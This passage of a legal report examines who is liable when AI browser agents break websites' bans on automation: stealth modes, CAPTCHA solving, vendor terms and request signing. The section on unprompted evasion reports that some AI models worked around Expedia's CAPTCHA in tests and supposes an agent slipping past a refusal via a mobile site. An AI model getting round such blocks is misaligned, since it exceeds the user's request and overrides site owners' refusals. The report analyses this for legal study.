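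Selling a tool is not an offence under the Act, so a vendor that only supplies a program is in a better position than under section 1201. A vendor that runs the browser and solves the CAPTCHA on its own servers may itself be circumventing the measure. The Act does not cover other goods sold online, such as kettles, but members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a "Stopping Grinch Bots Act" that would extend similar rules to them.

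### Criminal cases over CAPTCHA evasion

In *United States v. Lowson* (2010), federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged four men behind Wiseguy Tickets, a company that had bought more than a million tickets and made over $25 million by reselling them. According to the indictment, Wiseguy paid programmers in Bulgaria to build a network of computers that posed as individual fans and answered CAPTCHAs automatically. Wiseguy also registered many false names and email addresses.

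Prosecutors charged the defendants with wire fraud, which is obtaining money or property by lying over a communications network, and with offences under the CFAA. EFF and other outside groups told the court that the case would turn breaches of a website's terms into crimes. Prosecutors answered that the defendants had also defeated technical barriers. In October 2010, Judge Katharine Hayden refused to dismiss the charges. Three of the men pleaded guilty the next month and later got probation, so no jury or appeals court considered the prosecutors' theory.

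After *Van Buren*, the CFAA charges would be harder to bring, but the fraud charges might be easier. Wiseguy paid full price for its tickets, and it was long disputed whether a buyer who pays in full can defraud a seller. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to get someone into a transaction can be fraud even if the liar doesn't mean to cause a financial loss. The lie has to be material, roughly meaning that it would matter to the other side's decision.

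Read literally, this could cover a stealth mode that presents software as a person to a kettle shop that refuses to sell to software. But prosecutors must also prove intent to defraud. A user who has never heard of stealth mode has no such intent, and prosecutors would have little reason to charge one. The start-up and the vendor know about the disguise, but a vendor that only supplies the browser is guilty of aiding a fraud only if it meant the fraud to succeed. Wiseguy built its system to defeat one ticket seller's rules for its own profit, which left little doubt about its purpose.

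Companies have also brought civil cases against CAPTCHA-solving services. In December 2023 Microsoft obtained a court order in New York and took over websites of a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts and tools for passing CAPTCHAs.

### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and websites have used it to protect their servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a site that compared auction prices sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. When eBay blocked its IP addresses, Bidder's Edge continued through proxies. Its traffic made up at most about 1.5% of eBay's requests, but a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, reasoning that others would copy it and together could overload eBay's site.

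The California Supreme Court applied a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), requiring damage to the computers or interference with how they worked. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff and had evaded its attempts to block them. The court ruled for Hamidi because the emails had neither effect. Intel's annoyance at their content and the hours it spent trying to block them didn't count as harm to the computers.

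The second point matters in anti-bot disputes because a site's largest cost is often its detection system. Amazon's staff time helped it obtain a short-lived injunction against Perplexity under the CFAA, but the same hours would not support a trespass claim under *Hamidi*. One kettle order puts no measurable load on a shop's servers, and an agent may request fewer pages than a shopper who browses.

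Large scrapers are easier targets for trespass claims. Novaknown estimates that SerpApi's alleged queries would make up roughly 1.5% to 6.5% of Google's search traffic. That is at least as large as the share that was enough in the case against Bidder's Edge. Google did not sue SerpApi for trespass, and under *Hamidi* it would have to show that the queries impaired its servers or were likely to.

A trespass claim has an advantage over other state-law claims because it can rest on harm to a server, as in X's revised complaint against Bright Data, rather than on copying, which federal copyright law governs. In Reddit's case, the New York judge dismissed claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were really about copying. A trespass claim fits a cloud-browser vendor better than a seller of software, since the vendor's machines send the requests.

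### Britain: knowledge and the supply of tools

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised without the consent of someone entitled to control access "of the kind in question". In a case about an American Express employee who looked up accounts outside her work, the House of Lords held in 1999 that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind.

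The kettle shop has consented to its customer's access to the account, but the Act doesn't directly address whether that consent covers the customer's software. The shop could argue that it consented only to visits by people. A user who never read the terms would probably lack the required knowledge, but a vendor that ignored a letter from the shop would struggle to use that defence. The shop couldn't sue under the Act in any case, because the Act creates crimes but not civil claims.

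Under section 3A of the Act, it is an offence to make or supply an article, including a program, intending it for use in a computer-misuse offence, or to supply one believing that it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. Adam Mudd, who as a teenager built and sold a service for knocking websites offline, went to prison in 2017 after pleading guilty to offences that included this one. His service had one obvious use, whereas a stealth browser may be used for lawful work such as filing insurance claims. Under the prosecution service's guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is on general sale through legitimate channels and has wide lawful use.

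Fraud law has reached further than the Computer Misuse Act in disputes over tickets. Peter Hunter and David Smith, two British touts, used software and many identities to buy more tickets than sellers allowed. In 2020, Hunter was sentenced to four years in prison and Smith to two and a half, and the Court of Appeal upheld their convictions the following year. Regulations made in 2018 create a specific offence of using software to exceed a ticket limit for profit. A fan whose agent buys two seats within the limit commits no offence under those regulations.

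### The European Union: Ryanair and personal data

A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right when it involves breaching a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Member states must also punish the sale of programs designed or adapted primarily for such offences, if the seller intends that use. According to the directive's preamble, a breach of terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. A CAPTCHA may be a security measure, but someone whose agent solves one to reach their own account has a good argument that they had a right to access it. EU copyright law has rules on digital locks much like those in section 1201, and these rules also cover sellers.

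Most of the guidance on automated access comes from the airline Ryanair's years of court cases against travel sites that collect its fares. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison company, had ticked a box accepting Ryanair's terms, which banned commercial scraping. It argued that EU database law gave it a right to use the data anyway. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this right exists only for databases the law protects. If a database is too ordinary to qualify, its owner may restrict its use by contract. Judge Alsup reasoned nearly the reverse, that copyright law stopped X from using its terms to control other people's posts.

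In 2014, Germany's highest civil court held that a travel agency did not compete unfairly merely by ignoring Ryanair's terms, even though it had ticked a box to accept them. The court suggested that it would have judged the case differently if the agency had overcome a technical barrier. In Germany, an agent that would otherwise compete lawfully may therefore commit unlawful obstruction by using a stealth mode.

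In 2023 the Irish High Court ordered Flightbox, a Polish company that supplied Ryanair fares to travel agents, to stop scraping Ryanair's site in breach of the site's terms. An intermediary therefore can't assume that only its customers are at risk. But in December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Ryanair about €256 million for abusing its market power to obstruct travel agencies. Ryanair said it would appeal.

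Data protection law applies to the personal data an agent collects, however the agent gained access to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing information about identifiable people, even if they have published it. In December 2024 the French regulator fined the company Kaspr €240,000. Kaspr's browser extension had gathered contact details from LinkedIn, including those of members who had chosen to limit who could see them. The fine was for taking the data against those members' wishes, and the regulator didn't need to show that Kaspr had used disguise.

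The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, so the kettle user is exempt. The start-up is not exempt, and the vendor usually has duties too, such as keeping saved logins secure, because it handles data on its customer's behalf. The GDPR also gives websites a reason to block bots. In 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million for designing Facebook's contact features in a way that let scrapers collect details of about 533 million users.

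### The laws compared

| Law | Conduct covered | Are sellers of the means covered? | Strongest precedent | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 (US) | Getting past an access control on a copyrighted work | Yes, by design, limited other use or marketing | *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals ruling against a bot's seller | The measure protects no copyrighted work, or its owner did not authorise it |
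| BOTS Act (US) | Circumventing ticket limits or queue rules; knowingly reselling the tickets | Not for supplying a tool alone | The FTC's 2021 settlements with three brokers | The measure did not enforce a posted limit or queue rule |
| Wire fraud (US) | Lying to obtain money or property | Only if they join or intentionally aid the fraud | *Kousisis* (2025) on fraud without loss; *Lowson* (2010) on CAPTCHAs | No intent to defraud, or the lie was immaterial |
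| Trespass to chattels (US states) | Interfering with a site's computers | Mainly if their own machines send the requests | *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which favours defendants | No damage or impairment |
| Computer Misuse Act (UK) | Knowingly unauthorised access | Yes, with intent or belief that an offence is likely | The House of Lords' 1999 ruling on partial permission | The account holder's consent, or no knowledge |
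| Directive on attacks against information systems (EU) | Access without right by breaking a security measure | Yes, if the tool is primarily for such offences and the seller intends that use | None yet on browser agents | The user had a right to enter |
| Contract and unfair competition (EU states) | Scraping against accepted terms; in Germany, possibly defeating a technical barrier | Yes, if they scrape the site themselves | *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) | No acceptance, or no technical barrier |
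| GDPR (EU) | Processing personal data without a legal basis | Yes, if they handle the data | The French regulator's 2024 fine on Kaspr | A legitimate interest, or purely personal use |

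## Who is responsible when an agent breaks a site's terms?

The user is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, because the user accepted the terms, but a claim against one user is worth almost nothing. Vendors' contracts pass responsibility on to their customers. A site is not a party to those contracts, so it can still sue a vendor that broke a law itself or knowingly brought about the breach. A vendor that rents out a general-purpose browser and has never heard from the site has a good defense to most such claims. That defense is weaker if the vendor advertises its browser as a way to get past blocks, or continues after the site complains.

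### What vendors ask of their customers

Browserbase's *Terms of Use* (2025) limit customers to lawful purposes and the service's "intended use cases", which the terms don't list. The company "disclaims all liability for unlawful or unintended use". Customers must also indemnify Browserbase by paying for any claims and legal fees that result from their use of the service.

Browserbase's terms don't specifically require customers to obey the terms of the sites their agents visit. Its documentation lists doing so as a best practice. The terms do prohibit customers from accessing Browserbase's own platform with "any robot, spider, or other automatic device".

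Anchor Browser's *Terms of use* (2025) similarly make the customer liable for everything that happens in its account, and allow Anchor to monitor, audit and suspend the account. The list of forbidden acts mostly protects Anchor's own service. For example, it bars customers from getting around Anchor's security features but doesn't mention anyone else's.

Some smaller vendors impose stricter terms. Asteroid's *Entropy Systems, Inc. Terms of Service* (2025) require the customer to keep every agent within other companies' terms, including their rules on automated access, even if Asteroid built the agent at the customer's request. Taken literally, this would prohibit the start-up from using Asteroid to buy a kettle at a shop that bans agents. If it did so anyway, it would break its contract with Asteroid, even if it had never accepted the shop's terms.

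WebScraping.AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) also make the customer responsible for complying with each site's terms. Customers may log in to an account only if it is theirs or its holder has authorised them in writing, and they may not create fake accounts. The company can suspend a customer when a site complains.

In its *Terms of Service* (2026), Scrapfly assumes that customers have obtained permission, "if necessary", from the sites they target. It also bans some uses even where the site allows them, including fake accounts and "auto bot buy" systems. The kettle assistant would probably fall under that ban. In November 2026, Scrapfly also banned automated use of coupons and gift cards, including those the customer owns.

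| Vendor | Customer's duty towards target sites | When the vendor may step in |
|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | No specific duty to follow their terms; use must be lawful | For any reason |
| Anchor Browser | No specific duty to follow their terms; use must be lawful | To prevent harm to Anchor, or if the law requires it, among other reasons |
| Asteroid | Must follow their terms, including rules on automation | If the customer breaks the contract |
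| WebScraping.AI | Must follow their terms; no fake accounts | When a site complains, among other reasons |
| Scrapfly | Must have permission if it is needed; no fake accounts or buying bots | At once for fake accounts, among other abuses |

A rule in a contract has little effect unless somebody checks that it is followed. *Browser Use*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, reports no technical guardrails in that vendor's product and no step at which a user must approve an action, though the user can stop the agent at any time. In a 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy*, Browserless told customers that it doesn't monitor or store the sites they visit. This protects the privacy of a customer's employees and patients, but it also means Browserless would learn of a breach mainly from complaints.

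Driftstack, a small vendor, explains why it puts the responsibility on customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) calls the customer "the party closest to the lawfulness of any given Session", because the customer chooses the site, supplies the login and has whatever relationship exists with the site's owner. This is fair about who picks the site, but it leaves out the stealth mode, which the vendor designed and may have turned on by default.

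Companies that deal directly with users similarly pass responsibility to them. The makers of Strawberry Browser, which has a built-in agent, require users to supervise it and to respect each site's terms, robots.txt file and "anti-automation measures". Anthropic makes its users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf.

The kettle buyer may have promised a browser company that they would obey a robots.txt file they have never seen and wouldn't know how to find. Law professor Goldman worries that if sites can enforce such barriers against individuals, people may face serious legal claims just for failing to check whether they have permission to visit each service.

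### Why these clauses don't bind the site

A contract can settle which of the companies that signed it pays, but it can't take away anyone else's claim. Suppose the kettle shop sues a vendor under section 1201 and proves that the vendor's software got past 10,000 CAPTCHAs. At the minimum of $200 each, the vendor owes the shop $2 million, and the shop doesn't have to wait for the vendor and the start-up to resolve their own dispute. The vendor can then demand that sum from the start-up under the indemnity clause, but if the start-up has only $300,000, the vendor must cover the other $1.7 million itself.

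An indemnity may also fail to protect the vendor. Browserbase's terms are subject to California law, which doesn't enforce a promise to indemnify someone for a future act they know is unlawful when they do it. A vendor that ignored a clear warning might therefore have to pay for the consequences itself.

The shop can't easily rely on the vendor's contract either. WebScraping.AI's customers promise the company that they will follow target sites' terms, but the contract gives those sites no right to enforce that promise. Anchor's contract also gives no rights to outsiders.

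Anchor accepts some responsibility for its customers by promising to defend them against claims that Anchor's service, used as permitted, infringes someone's intellectual property. A start-up facing a section 1201 claim over Anchor's stealth features might try to rely on this promise. Anchor could reply that getting past a digital lock is a different wrong from infringing a copyright, or that it was only following the customer's instructions.

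The clauses don't bind the site, but they may matter as evidence. A vendor can point to a rule against breaking sites' terms to show that it didn't want its customers to break them. The site's operator can answer that the vendor knew about the problem, wrote a rule and never enforced it. If WebScraping.AI does in fact suspend customers after complaints, that would help its defence more than a sentence in the documentation.

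### What Browserbase's writing guide shows

Browserbase's guide for its documentation writers, which was public in August 2026, bans "Stealth Mode" as a product name. Writers must direct customers who ask about stealth to "Verified", and from there to the company's tools for identifying agents. They may not claim that Browserbase has better stealth than others, or name protection products such as reCAPTCHA and Turnstile. Every rule in the guide is mandatory, and reviewers are told not to approve a change that breaks one.

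The guide bans promoting event ticketing, LinkedIn, banking, streaming or Apple's websites in demos, advertising or sales promises. Copy that touches on any of these has to go to the product marketing team first.

A site suing Browserbase would probably quote this file, because it shows that the company knows some customers want stealth and considers some sites too sensitive to advertise. Browserbase does not give its reasons in the guide, but they could include trademark law, a legal threat or relations with business partners. The list is not simply based on which sites ban bots. It expressly allows promotion around flights, although airlines such as Southwest and Ryanair have sued to stop automated collection of their fares.

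General knowledge of this kind is also different from knowing that a particular customer is breaking a particular site's terms, and the guide doesn't show that anyone at Browserbase had that specific knowledge. The guide's ban on promising access to LinkedIn helps the company, since it suggests that Browserbase was not trying to attract customers who wanted to automate LinkedIn. LinkedIn could reply that the guide controls only what Browserbase's writers publish, and that the service may still work on LinkedIn.

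Browserbase's public sales language may be more useful to a claimant than its internal caution. On the documentation page that advises customers to review sites' terms, the company asks, "Encounter a block you can't get past?", and answers that Verified supports it. This is not an admission that Browserbase helps customers ignore a refusal, since a block can be a mistake, but the company does not distinguish there between mistaken and deliberate blocks.

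Recordings could provide more specific evidence. Browserbase has a feature that may capture every click, keystroke and page view in a session, and its terms allow it to store the recordings for 30 days. A recording might show that an agent reached a notice banning it and continued. That wouldn't prove that anyone at Browserbase watched, but after a complaint the company could find it hard to claim it had no way to check.

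### How a site could hold the vendor responsible

#### For what the vendor did itself

The simplest claims don't depend on the customer's conduct at all. A cloud vendor's machines send the requests, which may expose it under the CFAA once a site has told it to stop. Its CAPTCHA solver may expose it under section 1201. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity also left claims under tort law open. (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as fraud or trespass.)

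If these direct claims fail, the site has to argue that the vendor is responsible for something that another party did.

#### For encouraging the customer

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court considered two companies that gave away file-sharing software. People used it mostly to copy music and films illegally, though it also had lawful uses. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service that closed after a court order, and made no effort to filter out copyrighted files. They also earned more from advertising as more people used the software. The Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that results.

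A claimant could look for the same kind of aim in how vendors advertise stealth features. Hyperbrowser, for example, says in *Which cloud scraping tool automatically handles CAPTCHAs and bot detection* (2026) that its platform "bypasses advanced anti-bot systems automatically". Hyperbrowser would find it hard to argue that customers discovered this use themselves.

In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Record companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were sharing music illegally. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. A claimant can show this intent only if the provider encouraged infringement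 or offered a service tailored to it. By the same reasoning, a warning letter alone would not make a browser vendor liable for its customers' copying. A stealth mode might still count as tailored to infringement, depending on what else customers use it for.

However, these are copyright rulings, and someone who buys a kettle copies nothing illegally. Ignoring a ban on bots isn't copyright infringement either. In the *World of Warcraft* bot case, the Ninth Circuit rejected Blizzard's claim that the bot's seller was responsible for copyright infringement by players. The players had broken a promise in their contract with Blizzard by using the bot, but had not infringed its copyright.

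A federal jury in Delaware applied similar reasoning in 2024, when it found that the travel site Booking.com had violated the CFAA by inducing another company to access part of Ryanair's website without authorisation. The judge threw out the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved the $5,000 of loss that the CFAA requires. A company may therefore be liable even if its own machines never access a site, but the site still has to prove its losses.

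#### For helping with a wrong

US law also holds people responsible for knowingly giving substantial help to someone who commits a tort. The Supreme Court explained the limits of this rule in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had no special connection to the attack. To be liable, they would have had to take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, and failing to remove bad users did not meet that standard.

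*Taamneh* is probably a better guide than *Grokster* for browser vendors. It concerned an anti-terrorism law, but the Court based its reasoning on general rules about helping wrongdoers, which apply well beyond copyright. Those rules favour a vendor that treats all customers alike, but are less helpful to one whose engineers adjust a stealth mode for a single customer whom a particular site keeps blocking.

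The kettle shop cannot rely on them if its only complaint is that the user broke its terms. A breach of contract is not a tort, so there is no tort for the vendor to help with. The shop would need to show that the user or the start-up also committed a tort.

#### For interfering with the user's contract

The claim that best fits a ban on agents is interference with contract, the tort of getting someone to break a contract with another party. In California, the shop would have to prove that it had a valid contract with the user, that the vendor knew about the contract and intentionally caused a breach, and that the breach did harm. The vendor's conduct counts as intentional if it knows a breach is substantially certain to result, even if it doesn't want one.

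Before the shop complains, the vendor can say that it has never heard of the user or their contract. It surely knows that many sites ban bots, but that is probably too general to count as knowledge of the contract. A letter from the shop quoting the ban would give the vendor the knowledge it lacked. English law takes a similar approach, and treats someone who deliberately avoids finding out about a contract as if they knew about it.

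Blizzard had unusually good evidence for its interference claim against the seller of the *World of Warcraft* bot. The seller had told customers that the bot violated Blizzard's terms and charged them an extra five dollars a month for more protection from detection. A trial judge ruled for Blizzard, but the Ninth Circuit sent the claim back for trial because Arizona law also required Blizzard to show that the seller's conduct was improper, which was still in dispute. A stealth vendor would argue that its case is easier to defend because it sells a browser for the whole web, not a bot for one game.

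California has a similar obstacle. Since 2020, its highest court has required the shop to show that the vendor also did something wrong for another reason, such as breaking a statute, if either side can end the contract at any time, as is often true of a shop account. A shop that can prove a violation of section 1201 or the CFAA hardly needs the interference claim, but without such proof that claim may fail too.

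Harm is as difficult to prove in a claim against the vendor as in a contract claim against the user. But a shop that sues the vendor can add up the orders from all of the vendor's customers, not just one user's, and can ask a court to make the vendor stop.

### The vendor's best reply

A vendor's strongest argument is that it sells a general tool with many lawful uses. The Supreme Court accepted such an argument in 1984, in a case that film studios had brought against Sony over its Betamax video recorder. The Court ruled that selling the recorder did not make Sony responsible for customers' copyright infringement, because people could also use it lawfully. A cloud browser also has lawful uses, such as filing an insurance claim, testing a company's own website or collecting a patient's records for that patient.

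Stealth mode has lawful uses too. Anti-bot services sometimes block people and programs that a site's owner would have welcomed, and a company may want to test whether a disguised browser can get past its own defences. A site's terms may also permit what its anti-bot service blocks, because lawyers write the terms and an outside company may run the service. So a vendor can't assume that every block means the site's owner has refused access.

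The scale of the service also weighs against holding the vendor responsible. If Browserbase serves 35 million sessions a month, its employees cannot read the terms of every site those sessions visit, and automating the review would require settling legal questions on which judges disagree.

A vendor's argument that it can't read millions of contracts is strongest before anyone has complained. Once it receives a letter about one shop, it can stop its browsers from opening that shop's address. Some vendors already treat sites differently. WebScraping.AI reserves the right to charge extra for sites that are "protected, high-risk, or technically challenging", so it must have some way to identify them.

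A court might treat a vendor as knowing what its customers do even if the vendor keeps no record of the sites they visit. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Keeping no logs for the sake of privacy isn't enough to meet that test, though deleting them after a complaint might be.

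Vendors can impose stricter control. Under 0daylabs' *Terms of Service*, which cover a service for jobs such as website testing and monitoring, the permitted uses "assume prior authorization on the Target Domain". A cloud-browser vendor with this rule would rarely face complaints from sites, but it would lose many of its customers, including patients who want an agent to fetch records from a hospital portal that never answers requests for permission.

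### When nobody told the agent to evade

In every case so far, someone chose to disguise the agent. But an agent may also work around a restriction without being asked to, as some models did when they encountered Expedia's CAPTCHA in the tests.

Suppose the start-up uses a browser with no stealth mode. The shop displays a notice refusing automated visitors, so the model opens the shop's mobile site and buys the kettle there. The user asked only for a kettle, and neither the start-up nor the vendor chose to get around the notice.

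The user could still have breached the shop's terms, because a person can break a contract without meaning to. Claims that require intent would be much weaker. It is hard to argue that the start-up intentionally caused a breach if it didn't know what the model would do. Section 1201 doesn't require intent in civil cases, but a court may reduce or cancel the damages if the defendant had no reason to think it was violating the law.

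That leaves negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The start-up and the model developer would have trouble claiming surprise, because researchers published the Expedia results in 2025. A careful start-up could instruct the model to stop and ask the user when it meets a refusal, and could check its records to see whether the model follows that instruction. But US courts generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which are probably the only kind the shop has. A site with a legitimate grievance might therefore have a legal claim only against the user.

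The user is least able to prevent an agent from breaking a site's terms. Anthropic's terms may make the user responsible to Anthropic for what Claude does, but the user may not be watching and can't change how the model reacts to a refusal. The start-up can change that in its own product. The model developer can change it in every product that uses the model, and can test for the behaviour before release.

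### Four cases

The same five questions help determine who is responsible in very different situations. In each case below, the site's terms ban automated visitors and the site has not yet written to anyone.

| | Kettle, local browser | Kettle, stealth cloud browser | Price collection without an account | Mass account creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the site? | User | User | Customer | Customer |
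| Who ran the browser? | User | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Who set the disguise? | Nobody | Vendor or start-up | Vendor or customer | Vendor or customer |
| Who knew of the refusal? | User, on paper | User, on paper | Perhaps nobody | Customer |
| Who could have stopped it? | User, start-up | User, start-up, vendor | Customer, vendor | Customer, vendor |
| Who is probably responsible? | User | User; the vendor too if it bypassed a digital lock | Perhaps nobody | Customer; the vendor too if it knowingly helped |

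#### The kettle in a local browser

Suppose a user asks a start-up's assistant to buy a kettle from a particular shop whose terms ban agents, and the assistant does so in the user's own browser. The user has an account with the shop, so they have probably accepted the ban and are now in breach of it, even if they never read it. The start-up hasn't accepted the terms, and in the western United States it probably hasn't broken computer-access law either.

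The user therefore appears legally responsible, although the start-up is better placed to solve the shop's problem. If 50,000 people use the assistant at this shop, the shop has 50,000 claims worth perhaps ten cents each. The start-up could end all those visits with one update that stops the assistant from opening the shop's site. Once the shop has written to the start-up, an interference claim is the most obvious way to pressure it, despite the difficulties with that claim.

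#### The same kettle in a stealth cloud browser

The user still asks for the same kettle and breaks the same terms. But the vendor's machine now visits the shop's site, through a connection that seems to belong to a household, and the vendor's software solves the CAPTCHA.

Driftstack argues that the customer is closest to the lawfulness of a session, but this doesn't fully fit the case here. The user chose the shop, and the start-up may have just kept the vendor's default settings. If so, the decision to disguise the browser was mostly the vendor's. The start-up would be more responsible if it had compared vendors and picked the one that got into this shop most often.

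Even without a letter, the vendor may be liable under section 1201 if the CAPTCHA protects the shop's own copyrighted pages. After a letter, the vendor may also face a CFAA claim. It could then block all its customers from using its service on the shop's site, or ask the start-up to show that the shop has agreed to the visits. If it does neither and loses in court, it can try to recover what it has to pay from the start-up under their contract.

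A court that asked whom the agent was acting for would be more lenient towards both companies, because they were doing what the user wanted. That might help them against the CFAA claim, but the user had still agreed to shop without an agent.

#### Price collection without an account

A price-comparison company rents cloud browsers to read 20,000 of a shop's public product pages every night. It has no account with the shop, and no shopper has asked for the data. The company chose the shop and alone decides how many pages to read, so if anyone is responsible, the company is.

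But there may be no breach. If the terms are only behind a link at the foot of each page, the company probably hasn't accepted them, which would leave no contract for the vendor to interfere with. The shop's terms therefore give it less help against 20,000 nightly visits than against one kettle order, though it may dislike the visits far more. It would have to rely on other claims, such as copying or the load on its servers.

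If the shop wrote to the company about the site's terms and the company kept returning to the site, those terms could bind the company. The vendor would still have a good defence until the shop wrote to it as well.

#### Mass account creation

A marketing firm uses cloud browsers to open 5,000 accounts at an online shop under invented names and post fake reviews. The agent has to tick a box accepting the terms for each account, so the firm enters into a contract 5,000 times and breaks it within minutes each time. It can hardly claim ignorance, since the scheme works only if the shop believes each account belongs to a different person.

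The shop may have a fraud claim as well as a contract claim, because the firm lied to get accounts. Fraud is a tort, so the rules on helping someone commit a wrong would apply to the vendor. Under *Taamneh*, the vendor isn't liable just because it failed to notice the fraud. Its position would be much worse if it had seen what the firm was doing and kept solving CAPTCHAs and supplying a new home connection for each account.

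A vendor can tell when one customer is filling in the same sign-up form thousands of times under different names, even if it knows nothing about the site's terms. WebScraping.AI and Scrapfly both forbid fake accounts on any site, and Scrapfly threatens immediate suspension without a refund. Honest customers sometimes open many accounts too, for instance to test their own sign-up page. A vendor could allow for that by capping how many accounts a customer can open at one site until the customer shows that it owns the site or has the owner's permission.

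## Could agents identify themselves instead of hiding?

Agents can already identify themselves in a way that is hard to fake, by signing each request they send. The kettle shop can use the signature to verify which company runs the agent, but the signature doesn't show that the agent will behave, that a user asked for the visit or that the shop has agreed to it. Few agents sign their requests so far, partly because many sites block visitors that identify themselves as AI agents but admit the same software when it presents itself as an ordinary browser.

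### What agents disclose today

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025.

| What the documentation shows | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Stable user-agent string and published address ranges | 7 |
| Chrome-like user-agent string and residential or local addresses | 6 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
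| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of access | 16 |
| Signs its requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

The researchers relied on public information and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have documented. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A Chrome-like user-agent string also isn't always a disguise. When a local agent browser built on Chromium sends one from the user's own address, the string accurately describes the browser.

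Browser Use is a clearer case. The AI Agent Index lists no way for its agent to identify itself to people or websites, and quotes the company's statement that its browsers are "stealth by default". The Index also infers from the company's promise to bypass CAPTCHAs and anti-bot systems that its agents don't obey robots.txt. That is plausible, but an agent that can bypass those systems could still obey robots.txt.

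### How a signed request works

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and lists of IP addresses go out of date because the customers of a cloud company share and exchange them. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces both with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, normally on its own website.
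2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the site's name and the period for which the signature is valid.
3. The request tells the site where to find the public key. The site, or an anti-bot service in front of it, fetches the key and checks the signature.
4. The site decides under its own rules whether to admit the visitor.

Nobody can make a valid signature without the private key, and a signature made for the kettle shop won't work at another shop. But someone who copied a signed request could send it to the same shop again until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before.

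A stolen key is a bigger problem, because the operator can't cancel it everywhere at once. The operator can only remove the public key from its own website, and other sites may keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh their copies.

Signing requests suits cloud browsers, because their vendors can keep the private key on their own servers. It is harder for a local agent browser, since a key stored on millions of users' computers wouldn't stay secret for long. The maker's server could sign each request instead, but it would then take part in every visit. That might weaken the argument that worked for Perplexity, that the user, not the company, enters the site.

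### What a signature leaves open

If the start-up's vendor signs its requests, the kettle shop can be confident that the vendor's browser sent them, and it knows whom to write to if something goes wrong. The signature is like the number plate on a hired car, which leads to the rental company but doesn't identify the driver.

The start-up can add its own signature. Meunier and Major give the example of a user, Alice, whose agent works through a remote browser. Both the agent and the browser sign, and the site can check that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature. But the two signatures don't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because multiple signatures do not by themselves "express authorization, delegation, or consent", as Meunier and Major write. The shop would therefore know both companies but still have no evidence that the account holder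 wanted a kettle.

A signature also doesn't show that an AI model is making the decisions. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too. A vendor that rents signed browsers to thousands of customers may be signing for a shopping assistant in one session and a price scraper in the next.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a Web Bot Auth working group. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes verifying the end user, tracking a bot's reputation, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and detecting bots that don't take part. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity layer shows who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

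Vendors' advertising can blur this. On its product page, *Your agent needs a passport, not a disguise*, Browserbase calls the signature "cryptographic proof of who your agent is and who it represents". The company is more careful in its documentation, where it tells customers that a valid signature "doesn't grant access" or log the agent in to a user's account.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is in use but isn't yet a finished standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the IETF approved the working group's charter that October. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026. It missed that date, adopting its first document only on 1 September, according to Rijo's timeline.

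By then several large companies were already signing some of their traffic. Google signs some of its agent's requests on an experimental basis, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and use signatures only as an additional check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a signed browser for agents as a preview, but its *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* warns customers that site owners may still block signed agents. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agent payments on the same foundation.

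*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing findings by DataDome, that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. Amazon had begun to block Muse about three weeks earlier, so it could already recognize the assistant without a signature.

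#### Cloudflare's signed agents

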